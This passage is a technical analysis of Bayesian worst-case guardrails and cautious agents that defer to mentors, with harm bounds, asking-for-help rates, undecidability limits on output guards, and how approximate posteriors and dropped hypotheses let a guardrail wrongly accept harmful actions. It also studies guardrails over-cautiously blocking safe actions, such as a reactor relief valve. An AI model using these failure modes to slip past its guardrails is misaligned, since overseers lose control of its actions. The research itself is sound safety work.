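If the twin starts with a hundredth of the truth's prior weight, its weight is 0.009 when the truth's reaches 0.9. With α at 0.001, the twin is in the plausible set and the worst-case rule rejects *a*. More data may raise the truth's weight, but they raise the twin's in proportion, because the agent never tries *a* and so never gets the evidence against the twin.

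If the twin assigns probability one half to harm from *a*, each safe trial of *a* roughly halves the twin's weight. Four would take it below the cut-off, but the guardrail blocks every trial.

Raising α to 0.01 would remove this twin, but the safety guarantee limits α. Under the prior based on program length, the limit is δ times 2 to the power −*L* for a true hypothesis of *L* bits. Once the truth has nearly all the weight, a twin whose program is *k* bits longer keeps a weight of about 2 to the power −*k*. With α at that limit and δ = 0.05, the twin stays in the plausible set if *k* is no more than about *L* + 4. The extra instruction that adds the disaster can therefore be as long as the whole description of the world, and most actions an agent might propose have far shorter descriptions than that.

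The agent makes no reasoning error in rejecting *a*, because the data would look exactly the same if the twin were true and *a* were a disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, another leads to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. Ebtekar and Cohen note that an agent in a general environment can be sure of eventually learning the best policy only if it tries every finite sequence of actions, including those it can't recover from.

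### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter used the same kind of twin to prove that a cautious agent is safe. Their agent has no separate guardrail. It chooses actions to earn reward, a number between 0 and 1 at each step, and its hypotheses predict observations and rewards instead of harm. At each step it takes the top-ranked hypotheses that together cover more than a share β of the posterior. For every policy (a complete rule for choosing actions), it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these hypotheses predicts. It then follows the policy whose lowest expected reward is highest.

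The agent can also let a mentor choose the action. To decide, it samples one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor according to their posterior weights, then calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. The mentor acts if that figure exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random positive margin, or if the agent's worst case is zero.

Let E be any event that has not happened yet, such as a coolant leak. The twin for E matches the truth until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Before E happens, the twin's weight is a constant multiple, *c*ᴇ, of the truth's. As long as the twin is in the set, any policy about to cause E has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore picks a different policy if one has a better worst case, and otherwise lets the mentor act.

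The hypotheses outside the set have a combined weight below 1 − β, so the twin is in the set whenever its own weight is above that. The truth's weight rarely falls far below its prior value, by the supermartingale argument that Bengio and colleagues later used, and the twin's weight stays in proportion. This gives Theorem 11:

$$P(\text{the agent itself causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,P(i^*)}$$

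The denominator is the twin's prior weight. If the truth has a prior weight of 0.001 and *c*ᴇ is 0.01, the twin's prior weight is 0.00001. A β of 0.95 then gives a bound of 5,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 5 per cent, β has to be 0.9999995.

The designers don't have to describe E or even be able to recognize it. The theorem covers every event that a program can detect within certain limits on time and memory, provided the agent's hypotheses include every hypothesis that runs within matching limits. If E takes longer to describe, its twin usually has less prior weight, and β has to be closer to 1.

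But the proof applies to improvements as well as disasters. As Cohen and Hutter put it, "pessimists respect precedent", and E could equally be the first use of a better catalyst. The twin that makes a sufficiently pessimistic agent safe also makes it over-cautious, because the agent would probably never try the catalyst on its own.

The mentor can break the deadlock. Cohen and Hutter assume that true rewards are always above zero. If the mentor causes E and the next reward is positive, that single observation rules out the twin, and the agent may then cause E itself.

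### Matching the mentor

Over time, the pessimism hinders the agent less than one might expect. As data accumulate, each hypothesis either loses all its weight or comes to agree with the truth about what will happen if the agent keeps acting as it does. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the predictions of all the hypotheses in the set converge to the truth in this sense. However, this result covers only the path the agent follows. A twin that predicts disaster after action *a* can stay in the set, because its predictions are exactly right on any path without *a*.

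If the agent keeps deferring to the mentor with at least some fixed probability, the hypotheses also have to agree with the truth about the results of the mentor's policy. Suppose the mentor's policy stayed better than the agent's by a fixed margin. The agent would keep deferring, so its worst-case estimate for the mentor's policy would become accurate. It would then choose that policy or one at least as good, which contradicts the assumption.

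Cohen and Hutter use this idea to prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's. The probability of deferring tends to zero, because the agent defers mainly when the mentor might do much better. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and an action that gives 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, whatever the value of β.

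These results include no rate, so they don't indicate how long an operator would have to keep a mentor on duty. The comparison also starts from the agent's current situation. Plaut and colleagues object that such a comparison counts an agent as successful even in "Hell", since nobody could do better from there. Cohen and Hutter must rely on Theorem 11 for any assurance that their agent stays out of such places.

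### How often the agent needs help

Cohen and colleagues obtained a finite bound for their imitator, which asks a demonstrator to act when its plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. Let θₜ be the probability that it asks at step *t*, let |A| be the number of possible actions, and let P(*i\**) be the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{P(i^*)} + 12\right)$$

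Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must approach zero, but the total number of requests can still grow without limit because the sum uses the cubes of the probabilities. If θₜ were 1/√*t*, the sum of the cubes would be about 2.6, yet the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

The bound is also extremely loose. In the travel-agent example, which has 17 possible actions, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if all the models start with equal weights. The imitator asked the mentor roughly 487 times. Because α must be smaller than P(*i\**), the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/P(*i\**). Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether a better rate is possible.

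The imitator is safe in a limited sense. While the true model is in the plausible set, the imitator never chooses an action that the demonstrator would never choose. If an event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, a further theorem bounds its probability with the imitator in charge, but this bound is also weak. With two actions, a prior weight of 0.001, an α of 0.00005 and 1,000 steps, the bound drops below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10 to the power of minus 32 million.

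Ebtekar and Cohen's agent averages over its whole posterior instead of using a plausible set. It is cautious because its hypotheses allow rewards as low as −M, for some large M. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, a new situation offers little to gain and possibly much to lose, so the agent avoids it. If even the best policy has a low enough expected value, a mentor takes over, and the frequency of these takeovers tends to zero.

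That agent relies on an ideal predictor that would have to be approximated in practice. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) derives a safety margin for this case. Suppose *b* is an upper limit on the total variation distance between the approximate and ideal predictions, for every policy under consideration. Raising the threshold for deferring by (M + 1) × *b* then ensures that the agent defers whenever the ideal value is at or below the original threshold. With M = 9 and *b* = 0.01, the margin is 0.1 on a scale where the best possible return is 1. The paper notes that safety-critical histories may be rare in training, so an approximation that is good on average could still be poor on those histories.

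### Asking for help without a posterior

Bayesian agents need a prior that includes the truth and a posterior they can compute. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces both requirements with an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, if the mentor's action is safe in one situation, it is nearly as safe in a similar one, and the added risk is at most proportional to the distance between the two. In the paper's model, each round carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent's chance of surviving all the rounds should approach the mentor's.

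A counterexample shows that similarity alone isn't enough. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, so asking for help in one reveals nothing about the next. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and slightly dangerous in the middle.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and a wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times can learn the correct action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses in the others, its chance of surviving all the rounds is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor always survives. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove more generally that if an agent's requests become rare, the gap between its chance of survival and the mentor's can approach 1 in the worst case.

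Their solution assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually follows one of them, which limits the number of mistakes. It asks for help when no earlier request in a similar situation supports the proposed action, which limits the harm from any one mistake. Both the gap in survival and the share of rounds with a request then tend to zero.

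The 2025 paper extends this method to earning reward in environments that are never reset and where actions can have permanent effects. It compares the total rewards of the agent and the mentor when both start from the same point and each follows its own path, so an agent in "Hell" scores badly if the mentor reached "Heaven".

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guaranteed average shortfall and the rate of asking the mentor shrink as T to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where T is the number of steps and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. If *n* is 1, this factor falls to 1 per cent after 10⁸ steps. If *n* is 10, it takes 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs perfect measurements of how far a new situation is from earlier ones.

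Some applications have no mentor. For these, Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that acts in the first round whatever the input can have an infinite expected loss. If every input is far from what the learner already knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

The table compares the assumptions behind these results.

| Work | Main assumptions | Role of the mentor | Guarantee |
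|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | True hypotheses about world and mentor are on countable lists | Acts when the agent defers | Eventually matches the mentor, with no rate |
| Cohen and colleagues | True model of the demonstrator is on a countable list, and α is below its prior weight | Acts when the imitator asks | Requests fade, with a finite but very large bound |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Truth has positive prior weight | One or more safe mentors take over when expected value is low | Limited shortfall against the best mentor |
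| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Similar situations call for similar actions, and the mentor's policy is in a learnable class | Shows the agent what to do | Chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's |
| Plaut and colleagues | The same, with a fully observed environment | Shows the agent what to do | Average reward approaches the mentor's |
| Liaw and Plaut | Independent inputs and the option to abstain | None | Average loss tends to zero, slowly in high dimensions |

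### The guardrail's own over-caution

None of these theorems bounds how many safe actions the worst-case guardrail rejects. They concern agents that choose their own actions and decide when to ask a mentor, whereas the guardrail only filters what another agent proposes. Bengio and colleagues list finding such a bound as their first open problem and suggest using a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour.

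A mentor could refute the twin of *a* by taking *a* safely, but this may take many demonstrations. The twin only has to predict a harm probability above C to block *a*. Suppose C is 0.01, *a* is completely safe, and the twin gives it a harm probability of 0.02. Each safe demonstration then lowers the twin's weight by only about 2 per cent, so it takes about 110 to bring the weight from 0.009 to below 0.001. If C is 0.00001, as in the earlier example with 1,000 actions, and the twin predicts a harm probability of 0.00002, the same drop in weight would take about 110,000 demonstrations.

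If the mentor never takes action *a*, the guardrail may block it forever. The theorems that assume a mentor limit how far an agent falls short of that mentor, not of the best safe policy. This is a serious drawback if the agent is meant to find solutions that people have not thought of.

The mentor must also be safe, because Theorem 11 does not cover events that the mentor causes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who almost never causes a catastrophe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. Even a safe mentor must be available in time, and Liaw and Plaut note that mentors can be costly or impractical at scale.

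### Undecidable policies

Guardrails also face a limit that comes from computation rather than missing evidence. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider a guard that reads each output of a language model and either blocks it or lets it pass. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden outputs, and it is decidable if a single algorithm can determine whether any given output is in the set. They prove that if the model can produce any finite string and the policy is undecidable, every guard that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

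A computable guard that blocks every output forbidden by an undecidable policy must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If it blocked only finitely many, an algorithm could decide the policy by running the guard and checking each blocked output against a list of those exceptions. A ban on programs that ever perform a harmful action is undecidable because a program might run a long calculation and do harm only if the calculation finishes, and no algorithm can determine for every calculation whether it will.

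The worst-case rule allows some risk of harm, so the result about guards that block everything forbidden doesn't apply directly. But Amer and colleagues also prove that, for an undecidable policy, every guard gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. If the agent can propose any string and no algorithm can decide which proposals have a true harm probability above C, this result applies to any guardrail a computer can run. Even a randomized guard is wrong with probability at least one half on some output.

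However, infinitely many errors need not mean frequent errors. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. For any probability distribution over outputs, a finite set of outputs accounts for nearly all the probability. A guard that classifies those outputs correctly and blocks everything else will rarely block a permitted output. A limit on output length also makes the set of forbidden outputs finite, so a perfect guard exists in principle, although no single algorithm can construct one for every limit. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a probabilistic guardrail to be very over-cautious in ordinary use.

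The twin is a more direct problem for the worst-case rule. It can make the rule block a safe action even with only two hypotheses and easy calculations, because the evidence that would distinguish the hypotheses is missing. The undecidability result, by contrast, holds even if the guard's designers know everything about the world.

Checking actions as they happen avoids the computational problem in some cases. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a specified set of actions if it can see and stop every action. A ban on opening a certain valve could work this way. But Bengio and colleagues define harm by outcomes, which are harder to check in advance. If the proposed action is to run a program or send a message, the guardrail may again have to predict what that program or message will do.

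### When rejection does harm

Rejecting an action is safe only if doing nothing is safe. Suppose the pressure in a reactor is rising and the agent proposes to open a relief valve. One plausible hypothesis gives opening the valve a harm probability of 0.02, while every hypothesis gives waiting a harm probability of 0.3. With the threshold C at 0.01, the worst-case rule rejects opening the valve and leaves the reactor with a 30 per cent chance of an accident. This doesn't violate the bound, which covers only the actions the guardrail accepts.

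Amer and colleagues make a similar point about information. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that someone needs to find a remedy, or a security tool might block an unfamiliar method that would reveal a weakness. They present these as possibilities, not documented failures, but argue that a safety assessment has to count the harm from blocked outputs too.

If the guardrail also checked "wait" as an action in the reactor problem, it would reject both options. Cohen and Hutter's agent hands control to the mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero. A guardrail without a mentor would need another rule for these cases, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst-case harm, even if that harm is above C.

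## Approximate posteriors: what inference error does to the bound

The harm bounds assume exact posterior weights. In the exploding bandit, a computer could calculate these by going through all 1,024 lists. With a large class of hypotheses, a guardrail has to use an approximate posterior, q(*i* | *D*), usually from a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to correct conservatively for its errors but don't derive a corrected bound. Their proof does show fairly directly how accurate q would have to be.

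### Three errors in one reactor

Suppose the guardrail in the reactor example uses C = 0.05 and α = 0.004, which is low enough for a failure probability of 5 per cent. With exact inference, it keeps the blocked-line hypothesis, which has a weight of 0.02 and a harm probability of 0.6, so it rejects the action. Three kinds of inference error could make it accept the action instead.

The network might get the weight wrong. If it gives the blocked line a weight of 0.002 and adds the missing 0.018 to normal cooling, the blocked line falls below the cut-off and the worst case drops to 0.02.

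It might instead get the weight right but misjudge what a blocked line would lead to, and estimate the harm probability at 0.04.

Or the guardrail might get both numbers right if it evaluated the blocked-line hypothesis, but its search for the worst case never finds that hypothesis.

Errors in the harm probability are the easiest to allow for. If the estimate under the true hypothesis is never less than 1/*r* of the correct probability, lowering the rejection threshold to C/*r* restores the guarantee. Since nobody knows which hypothesis is true, *r* must hold for all of them. A fixed margin of error works badly when C is small. If estimates can be too low by 0.001 and C is 0.00001, the corrected threshold would be negative, and the guardrail would reject everything.

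### How accurate the weights must be

A common measure of how well q matches the exact posterior is the total variation distance. Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, define it as half the sum of the differences in probability:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big|P(i \mid D) - q(i \mid D)\big|$$

The total variation distance between P and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any group of hypotheses. If this distance is at most ε, the weight q gives to any single hypothesis is wrong by at most ε.

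Total variation suits the posterior-average rule. Because harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, an error of ε changes the average by at most ε. When the network moves 0.018 of the weight from the blocked line to normal cooling, the average falls from 0.0145 to 0.0037, a change of about 0.011.

The measure is much less useful for the worst-case rule. The theorem for dependent data guarantees only that the true hypothesis keeps a posterior weight above δP(*i\**), which is 5 × 10⁻⁵ if δ is 0.05 and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of 0.001. An approximation could move all of that weight to the top-ranked hypothesis and still be within 5 × 10⁻⁵ of the exact posterior. The true hypothesis would then have zero weight, so any positive cut-off would exclude it from the plausible set.

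If ε is smaller than δP(*i\**), any α below δP(*i\**) − ε is low enough. But for a prior weight of 0.001, that requires accuracy to the fifth decimal place. For a 100-bit hypothesis, ε would have to be below 4 × 10⁻³².

The proof really needs a limit on the *ratio* by which q understates the truth's weight. Suppose q never gives the true hypothesis less than 1/*k* of its exact weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and at all times,

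$$q(i^* \mid D_t) \;\ge\; \frac{P(i^* \mid D_t)}{k} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,P(i^*)}{k} \;>\; \frac{\alpha}{k}$$

A guardrail that lowers its cut-off from α to α/*k* therefore keeps the true hypothesis in the plausible set, with the same failure probability as before. In the reactor example *k* is 10, and the lower cut-off of 0.0004 returns the blocked-line hypothesis to the plausible set. The requirement is one-sided, because giving a false hypothesis too much weight does not reduce safety as long as the true hypothesis keeps enough weight to stay in the set.

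A smaller α means more caution. Dividing α by ten makes the maximum size of the plausible set ten times larger, and false hypotheses take longer to rule out. In the exploding bandit, ruling out a list that differs by one point on an arm would take about five more pulls of that arm. With a prior based on program length, dividing α by 1,000 means that a hypothesis that fits the data as well as the truth but predicts harm can have a program about ten bits longer than before and still count as plausible.

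Leland and Choi prove that if q gives every event's probability to within a small ratio, the total variation distance is also small. The converse is false, because a distribution can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still get some event's probability wrong by an arbitrarily large factor. *New Results for the MAP Problem in Bayesian Networks* (2010) makes the related point that, for search algorithms, additive approximations are worse than multiplicative ones when the value sought is small.

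### Why dropped hypotheses are the dangerous error

If an approximate posterior spreads weight too widely, the guardrail includes hypotheses that the data have nearly ruled out and blocks some safe actions. The opposite failure, called mode dropping or mode collapse, puts the weight on the main explanations and loses the minor ones. The worst-case rule is meant to protect against harm when a minor explanation is true, so this failure removes its advantage over averaging.

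Whether training discourages mode dropping depends on the direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence it minimizes. The forward divergence, KL(P ‖ q), averages the logarithm of P/q over the exact posterior. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ P), averages the logarithm of q/P over the approximation. If q drops the blocked-line hypothesis and scales up the other two to fill the gap, the forward divergence is infinite, but the reverse divergence is only 0.02. Dropping a hypothesis of weight 5 × 10⁻⁵ adds 0.00005 to the reverse divergence, so training that minimizes it would hardly penalize the omission.

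This matters for an oracle built from a language model. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) explains that the usual way of fine-tuning such a model on a reward, while keeping it close to the original, approximates a posterior by minimizing the reverse KL divergence.

A small forward divergence isn't enough either, unless it is extremely small. A value of 0.0003 still allows q to understate a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵ by a factor of 1,000. The forward divergence is also harder to measure. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *PosteriorBench* that estimating it requires samples from the exact posterior, whereas the reverse divergence can be estimated from the approximation's own samples. But those samples can miss regions to which the approximation gives little probability.

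### Searching for the worst case

Even with perfect weights, the guardrail has to find the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. The most direct method is to draw hypotheses at random from the posterior. The chance of missing a hypothesis of weight *w* in *n* draws is (1 − *w*)ⁿ, which gives the number of draws needed, as shown below.

| Posterior weight | Draws for a 99% chance of finding it | Draws if q understates the weight tenfold |
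|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 228 | 2,300 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 92,000 | 920,000 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 92 million | 920 million |

The last two rows show the lowest weights the theorem allows, at δ = 0.05, for a truth with prior weight 0.001 and for one 20 bits long. The truth's weight is usually much higher. The search also doesn't have to find the truth, because any plausible hypothesis that predicts at least as much harm is enough. The guardrail can reuse its draws to judge many proposed actions, until new data change the weights.

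But each new search can fail separately, whereas δ covers the agent's whole run. For a hypothesis with posterior weight 5 × 10⁻⁵, keeping the total chance of a miss to 1 per cent over a million searches takes about 370,000 draws per search.

Bengio and colleagues suggest sampling at a low or gradually falling temperature. At temperature T, the search draws each hypothesis with probability proportional to its score raised to the power 1/T, so lowering T concentrates the draws on the highest scores. If the score is weight times harm probability, the search draws the blocked line 83 per cent of the time at T = 1 and 98 per cent at T = 0.5.

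Lowering the temperature works for the rule from the i.i.d. proof, which uses the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability, but it can make the worst-case rule miss the true hypothesis. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and a harm probability of 0.5, and a rival with nearly all the weight has a harm probability of 0.001. The rival has the larger product, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of drawing the true hypothesis from 2.4 to 0.06 per cent.

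The search should instead rank hypotheses by harm alone, but only within the plausible set. Whether a hypothesis belongs to that set depends on the combined posterior weight of all the hypotheses ranked as more probable, and a sample from the posterior doesn't provide that total. This is probably part of why Bengio and colleagues expect the set to be harder to approximate than the posterior.

This problem partly goes away if the prior weight and likelihood of any given hypothesis are easy to compute, because the network then only has to propose hypotheses. For each one, the guardrail multiplies prior weight by likelihood and divides by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses found. Missing hypotheses make that sum too small, so the resulting weights can be too high but never too low. For example, a search that found only the reduced-capacity and blocked-line hypotheses would give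 them weights of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 0.08 and 0.02. Any member of the exact plausible set therefore passes the test if the search finds it, and the only remaining danger is that the search misses one. The inflated weights again make the guardrail over-cautious.

### What training can guarantee

Bengio and colleagues propose amortized inference as their main remedy for both the posterior and the search. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, contrast this approach with older methods that must run again whenever new observations arrive.

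The older methods include Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves randomly between hypotheses so that, in the long run, it visits each in proportion to its posterior weight. But a finite run may never reach a small, isolated group of hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues suggest using Monte Carlo methods alongside amortized networks, and also to help train those networks.

Much of the cited work uses generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which Bengio helped develop. A GFlowNet builds an object in steps, for example by adding one link at a time between variables in a causal hypothesis. The network learns the probability of each step so that its chance of producing any finished object is proportional to a given reward. If the reward is the prior weight times the likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples hypotheses exactly from the posterior.

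One common training loss compares two quantities for each path that leads to a finished object. The first is the probability of following the path times the network's estimate of the total reward. The second is the object's reward times the share of it assigned to the path. The loss is the square of the logarithm of their ratio. If it is zero on every path, the sampler is exact.

*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the loss is at most *c*² on every path, the total variation distance is at most 1 − e⁻²ᶜ. The same condition gives the ratio that the harm bound requires. Adding up the paths to one hypothesis shows that the network's estimate of that hypothesis's reward is within a factor of eᶜ of the correct value, and adding up the rewards of all the hypotheses shows the same for the total. Each posterior weight is therefore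 too low by at most a factor of e²ᶜ.

With *c* = 1, the limit on total variation is 0.86, which is nearly useless. But *k* is only about 7.4, so dividing α by 7.4 would restore the harm bound. Losses that check single steps give weaker guarantees because errors can build up along a path. If paths have up to 100 steps and *c* is 0.1 per step, *k* could be about 500 million.

An operator can't check the loss on every path, so Lei and colleagues also offer a certificate based on random samples of paths from both the network and the exact target. Certifying a total variation distance of 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 98 per cent confidence would take more than 92,000 samples from the exact posterior, even if the loss were zero on all of them. An operator who could draw those samples would have little need for the network, and the certificate still wouldn't limit the ratio.

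Training normally controls the *average* loss over the paths it visits. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average loss limits the sum of the forward and reverse divergences, but only if training covers the paths on which the two quantities disagree. With an average loss of 0.0001 and perfect coverage, the sum is at most about 0.03. The limit rises to about 2.8 if training visits some of those paths 10,000 times too rarely, and it is infinite if training never visits one of them.

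Good coverage is hard to ensure. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) shows how a GFlowNet can keep sampling a region it already fits well while misrepresenting other high-probability regions. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (2024) also notes that mode collapse occurs in GFlowNets.

Sometimes more training doesn't help because the network can't represent the posterior. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, studied GFlowNets that use standard graph neural networks to choose the next step. These networks can't distinguish certain pairs of steps, so they give both the same probability. In one test, two graphs should have had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but the sampler produced them equally often throughout training. They fixed this problem in their tests by also giving the network information about the graph that each step would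 produce. The same problem could affect an oracle whose hypotheses are causal graphs.

That error is very large in total variation, but the worst-case rule could easily tolerate it. Lei and colleagues describe the opposite case, a branching tree of outcomes with equal rewards except for one, whose reward is negligible until the designer raises it to match the others. With a million outcomes and an initial reward of 0.001, the old network has almost no error in total variation but understates that outcome's probability a thousandfold. The table compares these cases with the two from earlier in this section.

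| Error in the approximation | Total variation | Largest understatement | Cut-off needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two graphs sampled equally instead of 0.9 to 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.8 times | α/1.8 |
| Blocked line at 0.002 instead of 0.02 | 0.018 | 10 times | α/10 |
| Hypothesis of weight 5 × 10⁻⁵ dropped | 0.00005 | Unlimited | None works |
| New outcome in a tree of a million | 0.000001 | 1,000 times | α/1,000 |

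In the tree, the loss on the path to the new outcome jumps to about 48. Lei and colleagues want to prevent such spikes, which make training unstable, so their method adds the same background amount to both sides of the comparison. They prove that this reduces accuracy somewhat. For a guardrail, though, the spike is a useful warning. A background amount ten times the outcome's reward would reduce the loss from 48 to 0.009, although the network would still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

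### How accurate learned posteriors are

The broadest evidence on overconfidence comes from simulation-based inference, in which scientists run a simulator many times to infer which parameters could have produced their data. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested the main algorithms on seven problems, from a toy example to the masses of two colliding black holes. They drew parameters from the prior, simulated data and checked how often the region meant to hold, say, 95 per cent of the posterior contained those parameters. An overconfident algorithm produces regions that are too small and miss the true parameters too often.

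Hermans and colleagues tested the algorithms with budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. For each amortized method and budget, they trained five networks and checked them on at least 5,000 new cases. Every algorithm was overconfident on at least one problem. Small budgets tended to make this worse, but large ones didn't reliably prevent it. Amortized methods tended to be more conservative than methods that fit one posterior at a time, which supports Bengio and colleagues' choice of amortized inference.

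Some of the other methods can also become more overconfident with each round, because they use the current approximation to decide what to simulate next. If the approximation wrongly excludes some parameters, later simulations may never test them.

Hermans and colleagues argue that wrongly excluding a plausible value does more harm to science than failing to exclude an implausible one. They show two approximations that score equally on a standard measure of divergence, although one is overconfident and the other conservative. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026), which revisits the study, says that perfect approximation is unfeasible and that avoiding overconfidence is a more realistic goal. The worst-case rule likewise needs an approximate posterior that doesn't wrongly exclude plausible hypotheses, even if it keeps some implausible ones.

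Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks consistently gave better coverage than a single network did on average, though the result could still be overconfident. Averaging helps the harm bound because the true hypothesis keeps at least a fifth of the weight that any one network gives it. If at least one network has that weight right, a cut-off of α/5 is low enough. This fails if all five networks drop the true hypothesis, which is quite possible when they share a design and training data.

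These tests are also much too coarse for a guardrail. They went up to the 95 per cent level, while a cut-off of 5 × 10⁻⁵ corresponds roughly to a region that holds 99.995 per cent of the posterior. At that level, an exact posterior would miss the truth 0.25 times on average in 5,000 cases, and one that missed four times as often would miss it once, so 5,000 cases are too few to distinguish them reliably. The problems had at most three parameters, and the results are averages, which don't show whether any single posterior is safe to use.

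One popular score for GFlowNets can be higher for a sampler that has learned the wrong distribution than for one that has learned the right one. The score compares the average reward of the samples with the average that a perfect sampler would get. Da Silva and colleagues applied it to two types of GFlowNet whose training provably leads to the wrong distribution. Both scored 100 per cent on every task where they were tested, while a standard GFlowNet that had learned the right distribution scored between 81 and 97 per cent. The faulty samplers found high rewards easily, and the score doesn't penalize them for the outcomes they leave out.

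da Silva and colleagues propose comparing the sampler with the target on small random groups of objects. In two tasks, this measure had rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.90 with total variation, and it was up to 1,000 times faster to compute. It would be a better check on an oracle than average reward, but it inherits the weakness of total variation for small weights.

*PosteriorBench* is the most direct recent test on language models. Its posteriors are over a model's responses instead of hypotheses about the world. The task is to sample responses that show a rare behaviour, such as profanity, with the same relative frequencies as the model would produce them. This resembles the guardrail's search for hypotheses that are plausible and predict harm.

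Xun and colleagues drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to get exact samples for comparison. They chose 21 tasks in which the behaviour had a probability between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. Drawing responses until one shows the behaviour is exact, but takes 1/*p* draws on average, where *p* is the behaviour's probability. They asked whether any method could produce such responses with much less computation without distorting their proportions.

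None could. Methods that only changed the model's instructions or adjusted its internal activations took little compute but stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Fine-tuning on exact samples kept improving and overtook them after about a million. In one example, fine-tuning reached a forward divergence of 3.1 after 3.7 million runs, while the best of several written instructions, chosen with about 19,000 runs, had a divergence of 25.

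A forward divergence of 3.1 means that a typical sample from the exact posterior is about 22 times less probable under the approximation than it should be. At 25, the factor is more than 10 billion. For comparison, a forward divergence below about 0.00007 would guarantee that *k* is at most 10 for any hypothesis with a weight of at least 5 × 10⁻⁵.

Xun and colleagues also tested GFlowNet fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues cite as a sign that amortized inference is feasible. With the same budget, it was no better than fine-tuning on exact samples, apart from a slightly lower reverse divergence at its largest budget, a difference smaller than the standard error. The trained methods mostly failed on the rarest behaviours, because they found too few examples to learn from. Combining several good samplers reduced the forward divergence without increasing the reverse one, which fits the argument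 for averaging several networks.

The benchmark used a very small model and responses of at most 50 tokens, so larger models may do better. But the task was also unusually easy, because a simple text search could detect each behaviour and exact samples were available for training.

*Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) notes that a common way to assess sequential Monte Carlo gives only an upper limit on a divergence, and the limit may be loose. This is the reverse divergence, so it could be low even if the approximation has dropped a hypothesis.

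### Limits from complexity theory

Better algorithms can't solve the problem for every class of hypotheses unless widely held beliefs about computation are wrong. Leland and Choi prove that, for distributions in general and any ε below 1/4, it is NP-hard to build an approximation that is within total variation distance ε and also allows simple probability queries to be computed quickly.

Approximating a single probability can be just as hard. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows this for networks that mix yes-or-no variables with continuous ones and contain no loops. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error below 0.5 when estimating a probability in such a network, and always answering 0.5 already guarantees an error of at most 0.5. The result applies to the harm probability under a single hypothesis as well as to the posterior, because a hypothesis about a chemical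 plant may be such a network.

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about the normalizing constant, the total used to convert relative weights into probabilities, but relies on a further mathematical assumption.

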